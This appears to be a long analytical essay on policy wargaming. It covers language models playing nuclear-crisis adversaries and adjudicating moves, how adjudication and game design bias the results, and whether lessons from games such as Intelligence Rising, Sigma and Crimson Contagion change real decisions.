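Brennan and colleagues have built personas of past foreign leaders from public information on sites such as Wikipedia, covering each leader's politics, style and way of making decisions. A persona built this way reflects the leader's public reputation, which may match what the blue team already believes. They also found that Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else. GPT-3.5 did so less. A host who used the smaller model to play a hostile adversary could therefore get a conciliatory one and conclude that diplomacy works.

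### Newer models in nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play against each other as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one game for each model against itself. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

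At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence, but no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list of options, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Real leaders sometimes make concessions, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962.

In an AI exercise, a red cell that never concedes would make a joint pause look hopeless to a blue team testing whether Beijing would accept one. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to concede, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, since one side won each game, usually by a knockout.

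Deadlines changed the results dramatically. Leaving out the games in which a model played itself, the records were as follows:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that opponents learned to ignore it, but in games with one it played ruthlessly and caught them off guard. The sample is small, and the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the change. Still, a host who tested GPT-5.2 in an open-ended game and then used it in a game with a fixed last turn could have ended up with a very different adversary.

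The models also made errors that would count as own-side bias in people. Claude often deliberately did more than it had announced. GPT-5.2, which mostly did what it had announced in that game, concluded that Claude must be bad at judging its own behaviour, and lost decisively. Payne calls this projection, and it is a form of mirror-imaging. Across the tournament, GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, while Gemini tended to overestimate it. Replacing a human red cell with a model therefore doesn't remove misjudgement of the opponent, and the direction of the error can depend on which model the host picks.

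These players were very different from the Russia of the Arctic game, which never made a nuclear threat. The models were newer, but the instructions also differed. The Arctic prompt penalised escalation, while Payne's models were in a contest for territory, and the profile of one of the two leaders described a taste for risk. A language model doesn't seem to have one fixed disposition that a host can look up before assigning it a role.

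### The same crisis with a different flag

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how much a country's name affects the choices language models make for it. Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 76 crises for an unnamed nuclear-armed state, then inserted each of the nine nuclear powers in turn. They asked eight models from American and Chinese developers to choose a response, from no escalation to nuclear use. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order. Together with 75 scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, this produced about 380,000 answers.

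The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. The crises were otherwise identical, so the difference must come from what the models associate with each country.

Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a model that played every country alike would be a poor red cell. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the models could also have picked up a caricature of North Korea from the same newspapers and policy papers that the blue team reads. The benchmark can't distinguish knowledge from caricature, because nobody knows what North Korea would do in these crises.

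The results give little reason to think that using a Chinese model can make up for the shortage of Chinese players. Of the eight models tested, GLM chose nuclear options most often, at 23 per cent, and ERNIE least often, at 8 per cent, though both are Chinese. The language of the prompt may matter too. All these prompts were in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

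The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This makes it risky to draw conclusions from a single game. If a model playing Russia made a nuclear threat in 30 per cent of runs, a single run would contain no threat 70 per cent of the time, and five runs would all contain none about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). The absence of nuclear threats in the Arctic game may therefore be weak evidence of how the model usually plays Russia.

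Inconsistency is easier to deal with in software than in people. The fifteen attachés could not have replayed their crisis a hundred times, but the institute could give the model the record up to any turn and ask a hundred times for Russia's next decision. That would show whether the move the officers faced was typical, though not how they would have reacted to the alternatives.

### Whose bias a model brings

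*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) states that models can generate ideas "without human bias or emotion", but it also lists interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that need human insight. The first claim is partly plausible, because some of the pressures that spoil a human red cell are social and probably affect a model less. A model has no career to protect and no friends on the blue team, and it won't hold back a winning move because a senior officer is watching.

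The host still chooses the model, writes the prompt, decides what information the adversary receives and can discard a game that looks odd. A specialist in a human red cell can object that the role description misrepresents Beijing, but a model will usually play the part as written or drift from it without explaining why. The model also picks up assumptions from its training text, and the host did not choose these and may not notice them. Payne wonders whether Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable made his models so ready to use them.

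Efforts to make a model more realistic can make this worse. After the Arctic game, Wolfe recommended that the prompt include sensitivity to humiliation, readiness for brinkmanship and a profile of the leader. These may describe Russian policy accurately. But if experts on Russia write the description and similar experts judge the model's play realistic, the exercise has mainly shown that the model can follow instructions. A NATO officer who loses to the model has learned what Western experts think of Putin, which those experts could have explained without a game.

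A better test would use real government decisions. The host would describe a situation, have the model choose as Russia or China, and compare its choices with what that government did. The events would have to be more recent than the model's training text, since the model might otherwise have memorized the outcome. The host would also have to fix the prompt before seeing the results, to avoid tuning it to fit them. Generalists, area specialists and willing people from the country itself could answer the same questions. Their answers would provide some evidence about whom to put in the red cell.

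## How outcomes are decided and how much a result can show

Someone outside the red cell usually decides whether its moves succeed, however well it plays. A team playing China can announce a blockade of Taiwan, but the facilitator rules on whether the ships get through and how many chips the American companies lose. Each ruling sets up the next turn, so one mistaken ruling can affect everything the players do afterwards.

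### Ways of deciding a move

The UK government's *Wargaming Handbook* sorts adjudication by how much freedom the adjudicator has. Rigid adjudication, the oldest method, follows fixed rules and data. In the 1820s Prussian umpires used tables and dice to work out what a cannon would do to a line of infantry. By the 1870s many umpires had turned to their own judgement because the tables were too slow, according to *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026). *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) adds that looser methods became more popular as wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870.

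Bias written into a fixed rule pushes every game in the same direction. It can also be hard to tell where the numbers in a table came from. In the US Naval War College's Halsey programme, student officers play out near-future naval wars using tables based on exercises, real operations, intelligence and a book of results from earlier student games. A misjudgement in an early game could therefore be used as data years later.

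Free adjudication leaves the decision to experts. According to CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, this lets referees deal with situations the rules don't cover, but it takes a lot of their time and leaves plenty of room for their opinions and biases. Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022), in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*, summarise a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the Naval War College's games. He pointed out that experts follow rules too, but keep them in their heads and base them on personal experience. Players can't see these rules, so they can't check or dispute them.

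In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules supply a result and the adjudicator may change it. Ugaki did this in a wargame before Midway, when he cut nine bomb hits to three. Adjudicators step in when a result looks wrong to them, so surprising results are the most likely to be changed. The UK government warns about a similar habit, pulling extreme results towards the average, because it can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

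Players and adjudicators can also settle an outcome by consensus. This takes power away from a single referee, but if the participants share a mistaken belief, the outcome will reflect it. The players in Washington who agreed that a hidden superintelligence would beat them had no way to find out whether they were wrong.

In a matrix game, a player gives several reasons why an action should work, the other players may object, and a short debate leads to a ruling, often made with dice. Jeremy Sepinsky, who designs wargames at the research organisation CNA, told the Naval War College forum that debate works well when there are few players and nobody knows what figures to put into a model, conditions that fairly describe AI strategy. He also thought people should believe the resulting story about as much as they trust its authors.

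Debate favours people who argue well. To reduce this advantage, Epstein describes having everyone write down the odds separately and reveal them at the same moment. The group then uses the median, so a single eloquent or extreme player has little influence, though beliefs shared across the group still have a great deal of influence.

Most of these methods can use dice, which make a ruling look impartial even though someone has to decide which outcomes are possible and set the odds. This is true whether the dice determine the result of a blockade or an AI's goals.

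### The adjudicator as the strongest player

Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the Naval War College, argued in *Adjudication* (2011) that adjudicators are themselves players, and the dominant ones. In ordinary battles, he says, umpires know how far a shell flies and can draw on long experience of small-unit fighting. They lack such knowledge and experience for a new kind of problem, such as an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. They must first decide what could happen and then which of those things did happen, although they know no more about the subject than the players. They also decide what each team finds out. He adds that if their expert advisers do know more than the players, the host should explain why the advisers aren't playing.

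This argument applies at least as well to a race to build AGI as to his own example, because a facilitator can't look up how often a stolen model has given a country a lasting lead.

Downes-Martin also thought adjudicators would be overconfident, because they tend to be senior people whose past success makes them trust their judgement in unfamiliar situations. This part of his argument is weaker, because he relied on psychological research about other tasks and did not measure how well any adjudicator performed. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising all have doctorates and work on AI, but their degrees are in the philosophy of science, computer science and information systems, and much of what they rule on is international politics.

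The published version of his paper, also called *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013), limits the complaint to games that explore unfamiliar problems and exempts those that teach officers about well-understood ones. Intelligence Rising fits neither category neatly, because it teaches people about a situation that nobody understands well.

He also complained that players' decisions are a poor guide to real ones because people can't tell what they would do with different information. The success of the role-players in Green and Armstrong's experiments seems to contradict him. But those role-plays had no adjudicator, so they are weak evidence about games in which a facilitator has to rule on every cyberattack.

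AI games also leave very little time for these rulings. One player who tried both the AI Futures exercise and a 90-minute game wished that either had responded accurately to people's creative strategies. Both seemed limited by how quickly the person in charge could improvise rulings. The player still thought the short game taught about as much as the long one, so hurried rulings may do less harm to what players learn than to the game's findings.

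Military adjudicators have the same problem on a larger scale. The Naval War College plays two moves a day, which leaves about two hours to adjudicate each. In one large game, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and sorting orders can take up to a third of the available time. Pellegrino said that players are usually unhappy with the results and conclude that the adjudicators don't know what they are doing. The players may be right, but Mouat (2025) warns against judging a game as good because one won or bad because one lost. Navy Warfare Development Command plays over email and allows two weeks to adjudicate each move, which isn't possible in an AI exercise whose participants are available for only one afternoon.

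### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising combines rules with free judgement. Each team has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, which roughly mean influence, military strength and hacking ability. A chart of possible AI advances shows which must come before others. The designers attached "concerns", or harmful side effects, to some technologies.

Suppose that, after the negotiations, the Chinese team secretly orders its hackers to break into Alphabet and copy its research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give this as a typical action. Alphabet's players use one action to open research hubs in Europe and Africa, and put most of their research effort into a more capable system. The American government team spends an action on the next election. Everyone commits before seeing anyone else's choices, so Alphabet can't improve its security in response.

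The facilitator resolves the break-in privately, using the two sides' cyber power scores and a roll of the dice. The scores help, but players word their actions freely, so the facilitator still has to use a lot of judgement on the spot. One facilitator might give China a 60 per cent chance of success, while another who thinks AI companies guard their secrets better might give it 40 per cent. If the attack works, China's research moves forward, and Alphabet may not learn why until the end of the game.

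The facilitator then announces the public results, adjusts the scores, updates a measure of global stability and describes the world two years later. Four teams take two policy actions each, so a turn can involve eight such rulings, not counting research.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention small differences in how facilitators resolved nationalisation and decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. These are two of the most important rulings in the game, but the study pools all the results, so readers can't see whether one facilitator's games tended to end better than another's.

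### Rules that come back as findings

American teams that try to nationalise a company face an extra check, which stands in for Congress or the courts. The facilitator may test the country's internal stability or set the government's soft power against the company's. Suppose a Chinese attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and an American attempt has the same chance but must also pass an extra check with a 60 per cent pass rate. The American attempt then succeeds 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6), even if both teams play equally well.

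Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that complete nationalisation is easier in China and often gives China an advantage. They also report that nationalisation offers the best chance of a good ending, especially alongside international agreements, and they recommend that governments explore it early. The finding about China's advantage thus came from a rule about American politics, and it then lent support to the recommendation.

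The rule has a good defence because it reflects a real limit on presidential power. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court made him give them back. Leaving the check out would bias the game in the other direction, by letting an American president take over Microsoft in an afternoon.

Players' responses to the rule are also more informative than the rule itself. American teams often settled for a partnership in which the government protected the company and the company kept the final decision on deploying radically transformative AI (RTAI). The designers made outright nationalisation difficult but didn't dictate that bargain, so a report could reasonably present the difficulty as an assumption and the bargain as a result.

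Treaties raise a similar problem. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI together, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder when more effort had gone into verification. The study reports that at least one team with substantial research resources usually defected.

A treaty with several parties is fragile even if most of them are honest, so this result does not show that nobody can be trusted. If four parties each keep their word 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all four do so in 41 per cent of games (0.8⁴), and at least one cheats in the other 59 per cent. The secret question may also prompt players to consider cheating, and they do not have to organise the violation or hide it from their own staff.

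However, players don't take every option a facilitator offers. They refused, for example, to delay RTAI for safety's sake. Players also chose to defect themselves, whereas dice and an extra check helped decide whether nationalisation succeeded. The defection result therefore deserves more weight than the nationalisation result, although it comes from only a few games.

Two other findings depend partly on choices made by the facilitators and designers. Several teams often reached RTAI together on the last turn, which the study presents as a recurring feature of AI races. In its example, companies rush ahead after a breakthrough becomes public. Sometimes a team makes that breakthrough, and sometimes the facilitator introduces it as an independent discovery. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of hostile actions between the two countries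 and unaddressed concerns about technologies. The designers chose which technologies came with concerns.

Adjudicators in much older games did something similar. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied American wargames from the Cold War and found that players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In one of the few exceptions, the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a pre-emptive strike order as a contingency but never got to decide whether to give it. A participant at the Naval War College forum said that drafting such an order is much easier than giving it, and that the game's controllers should have asked the players whether they wanted to go ahead. The use of nuclear weapons in that game may therefore have been the controllers' decision rather than the Soviet team's.

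The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who also designed the game and co-wrote the study, acknowledge "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". To their credit, they print the relevant rule next to many of their findings. Readers could not otherwise have traced the nationalisation result to the extra check.

### What a predictable result is worth

A result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives even odds to the hypothesis that an American president would find it much harder than China's leaders to nationalise an AI company. In a game, American teams then nationalise companies less often than Chinese teams do.

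If the rules already make American nationalisation harder, this result is likely whatever the truth is. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.85 if it is false. The reader's new probability is

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 51%.

The game has barely moved the reader at all. Now suppose that the hosts drop the extra check and bring in constitutional lawyers and specialists on China, who argue each attempt on its merits. The same result might have a probability of 0.7 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false:

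0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 78%.

The second game is less likely to produce the expected result, but it is far more informative when it does. Hosts tend to think about the first number in each pair, the probability of the result if they are right. They should spend more time on the second, the probability of the same result if they are wrong. If that probability is high, the exercise is self-confirming, even if it felt realistic.

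### Forty-three games that may count as three

Repeating a game helps much less when the same people design it, run it and recruit the players. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* results all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is about as precise as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent results. A correlation of 0 means that the results are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that every game repeats the first. Suppose the 43 games of Intelligence Rising have a correlation of 0.3, because they have the same designers and similar players. Then 43 ÷ (1 + 42 × 0.3) is about 3.2, so they are worth roughly three independent games.

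Running more of the same games would hardly help. At that correlation, even a thousand games would give only as much information as 3.3 independent ones, fewer than the ten you would get from one game by each of ten unrelated teams with their own rules and players.

The figure of 0.3 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real correlation. It probably varies with the question. Whether China invades Taiwan may depend mostly on who is playing, while the rules strongly influence whether companies outpace governments. With a correlation of 0.1, the 43 games would give about as much information as eight independent ones.

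Three independent games that all gave the first kind of result, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, would raise a 50 per cent probability to only about 54 per cent. Three results of the second kind would raise it to about 98 per cent. A host with a limited budget should therefore improve the test before adding games.

Some military wargamers avoid this kind of counting. Jeff Appleget, who teaches wargaming at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tells his students that wargames do not generate statistical data and that simulations are better suited to that. The advice is sound for a single game, but it is hard to follow in a study that reports what happened "in most games".

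### How well the remedies work

The easiest remedy is to publish the rules, including the odds behind important rolls and the reasons for them. Will Startin of Navy Warfare Development Command told the forum that a lead adjudicator reviews his team's rulings so that the team can explain the assumptions and sources behind each one. Published rules let outsiders find an extra check and argue about it. They don't remove the bias, and they help less when the facilitator makes up most of the rulings during play.

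Downes-Martin's remedy was to study adjudicators the same way as players, by recording what they believed and what they meant each ruling to do. A 2009 nuclear wargame at the Naval War College collected this kind of information from the players and compared the messages each side meant to send with what the other side understood. It did not collect such information from the adjudicators, although Downes-Martin thought it easily could have. AI exercises could start by having a notetaker write down the odds and the reason whenever a facilitator rolls dice.

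A second adjudicator might catch a ruling that the first would have let through. Epstein tested something close to this with AI models as adjudicators. He took 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. For each action, a player states the odds of success, the adjudicator turns them into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept the rolls the same and changed only the source of the target number, which was the rulebook, a model adjusting the rulebook's number, a model deciding alone, or a panel of four models. He says he found no earlier study that compared these wargaming methods while holding everything else fixed.

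When the same model ruled on the same actions a second time, it changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes if it had started from the rulebook and 14 to 16 per cent if it had decided alone. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than a repeat run did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The adjudicator's degree of freedom therefore seems to have mattered more than which of the two models was used.

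Success totals can hide changes in individual outcomes. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, about a tenth, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because 24 reversals went one way and 16 went the other. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed in every repeat run. The amount of disagreement among panel members did not predict which rulings were fragile.

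As Epstein predicted, a model given a starting number varied less than one without. He stresses that the experiment measured stability, not accuracy. A rulebook that always overrates China would produce consistent but inaccurate odds. The players followed a script, so the experiment could not show how a changed ruling would have affected their later decisions. Epstein belongs to the Long Game Project, which created the exercise, although the results cast doubt on one of the project's own findings. Human facilitators may behave differently from the models, but a host could easily check by giving two facilitators the same list of moves and comparing the odds they set.

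Two adjudicators are most useful when they disagree for good reasons. Intelligence Rising sometimes had more than one facilitator in a game, but its three facilitators had shared lessons with each other for years. A Chinese scholar would be more likely to object to a ruling on Beijing, and a former congressional aide to a ruling on Congress. Software alone won't provide this independent judgment, and wargamers at the Naval War College argued in War on the Rocks that more technology does not necessarily make a game more rigorous.

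Reruns with changed assumptions are a more direct test of the rules. At the end of the Cold War, FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned a wargame about merging with a division of General Dynamics. The players concluded that a different merger would be better. FMC's head disagreed and kept telling his team to think again, so they repeated the game several times with different assumptions. The answer stayed the same, and he eventually accepted it. The UK government tells the story as a lesson in leadership, but it also illustrates a robust result. He would probably not have asked for the reruns if the first game had supported his merger. Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, warned that senior people can damage a game by interfering, and a boss who tests only unwelcome results interferes in this way even if each rerun is fair.

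Changing an assumption can also overturn a result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The two sides avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The instruction seems to have mattered more than the new weapons, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they offer this as a hypothesis about why other studies found so much escalation. They also point out that repeating an unchanged game doesn't remove a bias built into its design.

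Intelligence Rising's designers could rerun the game without the extra check on American nationalisation, or give China one too. If American teams still chose partnerships with companies, the rule would no longer explain that choice. The designers could also stop introducing breakthroughs and see how often several teams reached RTAI together. They would need to change one rule at a time and use new players, since previous players will remember what went wrong.

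The last remedy is to record predictions before anyone plays. Epstein did this for his experiment, but no study seems to have tested whether it makes human adjudicators fairer. Hosts could write down which results they expect and how likely each would be if their main assumption were wrong. This would take perhaps half an hour and make it harder to present an expected result as a discovery. Someone other than the facilitator should keep the predictions until the game is over, because a facilitator who has just read them may help them come true.

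## Whether lessons from games carry over to real decisions

Transfer means carrying a lesson from a game into beliefs or decisions outside it. It raises four separate questions: whether the players changed their minds, whether they moved closer to the truth, whether an institution acted differently, and whether the lesson holds in a situation unlike the one in the game. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the others. For example, the games for Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive left Western officials more confident in a plan, and Ukraine did attack, but the forecast was wrong.

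### What players learn

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who facilitate Intelligence Rising, believe that the game has been effective in exposing players to the complexity and uncertainty of AI governance. They may be right, but they saw most players for a single afternoon and were judging their own game. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where much of the work on the game took place, describes it in *Intelligence Rising* as a way for decision-makers to experience the tensions and risks of a highly competitive environment. A player who leaves believing that AI development is a dangerous race has therefore learned one of the game's premises.

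According to the facilitators' study, Lara Mani and colleagues were going to carry out a proper evaluation. Mani, who works at CSER, studies how well role-playing games and other methods communicate catastrophic risks, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Lara Mani*. The evaluation does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. In Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), the trustees of the charity, which runs the game, acknowledged that they had not yet formally published what they had learned from evaluating its impact since 2019. They listed a paper on players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour as in preparation, and planned to bring in outside evaluators. Outside evaluators would help because the charity's chair, Shahar Avin, co-wrote the facilitators' study and may receive fees for running games.

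The best evidence that Intelligence Rising changes minds is that its facilitators grew more accepting of a Chinese victory over the years. According to the title of Adler's account of the AI Futures exercise, the game changed how he thinks about AI risk. Neither case shows whether the new belief is more accurate than the old one.

Age of Intelligence, another AI game, has had some evaluation. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran the three-hour game in December 2024 with thirty students and staff, who played major powers, technology companies, an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. The university gave out a questionnaire and interviewed 11 players to learn how people experience such a game and learn from it. This evaluation is useful for improving a course, but it doesn't test whether the players' beliefs about AI became more accurate.

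Research on other kinds of games has much the same gap. *Wargaming Preferences* (Rosen and Kerr, 2024) found that US Naval War College students who played a game called War at Sea regarded wargaming as a valuable way to learn. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed research on health emergency exercises, including tabletop exercises. Participants generally reported knowing more and feeling better prepared, but there was much less evidence on whether their organisations coped better with real emergencies.

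Reviews of educational games have somewhat firmer results. Wouters and colleagues (2013) pooled experiments on serious games, most of them computer games, and found that players learned more than people taught by conventional methods. The advantage averaged 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. But those experiments had answers that a teacher could mark, and nobody can yet check whether a player is right to believe that a stolen AI model would give China a lasting lead.

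A host could still score beliefs about near-term events. Suppose a player put the chance of some AI incident within a year at 30 per cent before a game and 60 per cent afterwards. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The player's error falls from 0.49 to 0.16 if the incident happens and rises from 0.09 to 0.36 if it doesn't. A survey taken right after the game would record the same change of mind in both cases, and the host would probably count it as a success.

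### Why a game persuades

Perla and McGrady (2011) argue in *Why Wargaming Works* that games persuade for the same reasons as stories, but more strongly. In their account, people at first believe everything they read, and only then, more slowly, separate fact from fiction. They do less of this sorting, or none, when they don't need to act on what they have read.

Players have to act in a role, move around a room, argue with other people in roles, and live with the results of their decisions. To keep playing, they have to think as if the game's world were real. Perla and McGrady conclude that players suspend disbelief twice, once when they enter their roles and again when they use those roles to build the story. Because players help create the story, its emotions and sense of responsibility stay with them after the game.

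There is little psychological evidence that lessons from games carry over to real decisions. In one experiment that Perla and McGrady describe, students read either a plain account of how George Washington became president or one written to create suspense about whether he would. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that Washington had been the first president, although they all knew it. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much", and the students were reading rather than playing a game. One step in their argument could even support the opposite conclusion, because if the need to act makes people check what they are told, players might check more than readers do. A direct test would put the same false fact in a game and in a written briefing, then measure how many people in each group still believed it a month later.

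If the account is right, it explains why games persuade people but gives no reason to think that what they come to believe is true. Perla and McGrady make this point themselves, and their main example is Dark Winter, a smallpox game that former senior officials played in June 2001. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. At that rate, if nothing is done to stop the spread, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection (10³), compared with 125 if each person infects five others (5³). The eightfold difference comes from the designers' assumption and not from any decision by the players.

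Sam Nunn, a former senator who played the president in Dark Winter, later described to Congress three weeks of simulated "shock, stress, and horror". He had concluded that public health was now a matter of national security and that the country was unprepared. He may well have been right, but much of the horror came from an inflated number. Some later exercises repeated the error by applying the game's assumptions to other diseases.

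A game can also mislead people by leaving things out. Perla and McGrady use the term "the sanitary fantasy" for games in which nothing goes badly wrong on the host's own side and nobody on that side misbehaves. Their example is a wargame of the American war in Iraq that leaves out anything like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which changed how the Arab world saw the United States. A free and capable red cell may not correct this, because the misconduct would be the blue team's, and few hosts want to script it.

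### Working through scenarios

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, tested whether working through scenarios improves experts' judgement. In experiments he reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts estimated the chances of several possible futures for Canada and Japan, then worked through detailed stories about how the different futures might come about. When a set of futures covers every possibility without overlap, their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. After the exercise the totals were often much higher, because experts found one story after another plausible and raised its probability without lowering the rest.

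The effect was strongest among the people Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs" with one big idea. Their open-mindedness made them readier to believe each story. Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found a similar effect in judgments about the past. Experts who imagined in detail how the Cuban missile crisis might have turned violent came to think violence had been more likely.

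Suppose an official gives a 20 per cent chance to people losing control of AI. A facilitator then describes four separate ways it could happen, and the official gives each a 10 per cent chance. The total is now 40 per cent, although the official has learned nothing new about AI. The first figure may have been too low because the official had overlooked some real routes to disaster. But if the official has also raised the chance of everything going well, both increases can't be right. An AI exercise usually follows only one future, so players never have to notice the contradiction.

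In October 2025, the AI Futures Project argued in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which that policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each government or company has already done whatever best serves its interests. If a country would gain by breaking an agreement, the writer has to explain why it doesn't.

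This can reveal several weaknesses. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may find they have no idea what it would involve. A plan to beat China to AGI may not explain what the United States would do with a one-year lead. Retraining programmes helped workers in earlier technological transitions but may fail if AI can also do the jobs people retrain for.

The organisation also found a flaw in its own plan while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had built a superhuman programmer. The writers realised that a robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance, many of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme on verification earlier in the story and changed their current policy priorities to match.

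This doesn't contradict Tetlock, because he and the AI Futures Project were testing different things. A plan that needs technology nobody has built is bad however likely the scenario is, and writing the story is a good way to notice the problem. Tetlock's experiments concern what happens next, when a writer who has fixed the flaws in a story begins to think it likely. The AI Futures Project accepts that this can happen. It warns that people rate events they can easily imagine as more probable, and that becoming "anchored" on one scenario is perhaps the greatest risk. Its remedy is to write many scenarios and prefer policies that work in most of them. But when Tetlock's experts considered several futures, their probabilities no longer added up to 100%.

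The writer's beliefs also influence which policies pass scenario scrutiny. The AI Futures Project argues that legal liability for AI companies would do little in the world of *AI 2027*, where a company is racing a Chinese rival and may be about to lose control of its AI. It grants that liability would look better to someone who worries mainly about people misusing AI. Scenario scrutiny therefore works well for exposing plans that their supporters can't make work, but much less well for settling disputes between people who expect different futures, although it does show them where they disagree.

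The organisation also says that its tabletop exercise produces scenarios in which everyone is roughly following their incentives, because each player pursues the goals of a role. But players can only follow incentives as they understand them, and a reader of the article objected that some leaders act on ego or whim. Researchers could settle part of this with an experiment in which half of a group of policy teams write a scenario for their proposals while the other half spend the same time on ordinary argument. Reviewers who didn't know which method each team had used would then look for flaws in the proposals.

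### Warnings that changed little

In the 1960s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a series of games about Vietnam called Sigma, some of which included senior officials. H. R. McMaster's history *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) describes the two held in 1964. In the September game, the United States gradually increased its bombing of North Vietnam. The North did not give in but sent more help to the insurgents in the South, and the American side was drawn towards a ground war with no good way out.

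The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965 and landed marines at Da Nang the same month. By the end of 1968, more than half a million American troops were in South Vietnam, and North Vietnam was still fighting.

The game doesn't seem to have changed many minds. George Ball, the under secretary of state, used its results in a memorandum against escalation that October, but he was already a sceptic. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, kept arguing for much heavier bombing. Both positions were compatible with the results, which suggested that gradual bombing would fail but could not show whether a massive attack would have done better.

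Officials could also have believed the warning and escalated anyway. In March 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that 70 per cent of the American aim in Vietnam was to avoid a humiliating defeat. For someone with that aim, a poor chance of success might still look better than leaving. The Sigma games are therefore weaker evidence that leaders ignore games than popular accounts suggest. They do show that leaders may still choose an option after a correct warning about it if every alternative looks worse to them.

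The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a pandemic exercise, between January and August 2019 with many federal agencies, twelve states and dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that an October 2019 draft report on the exercise described confusion over which agency was in charge, too little money, and trouble obtaining protective equipment and other supplies. All of these problems occurred again within months, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

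In September 2019, President Trump signed an executive order to improve influenza vaccines, which the White House said was a response to the exercise. The first confirmed American case of COVID-19 came in January 2020, about three months after the draft report, and nobody could have rebuilt the country's supply of masks by then. It is fairer to criticise officials for being slow to buy supplies in the first weeks of 2020, even though they had a recent list of likely shortages.

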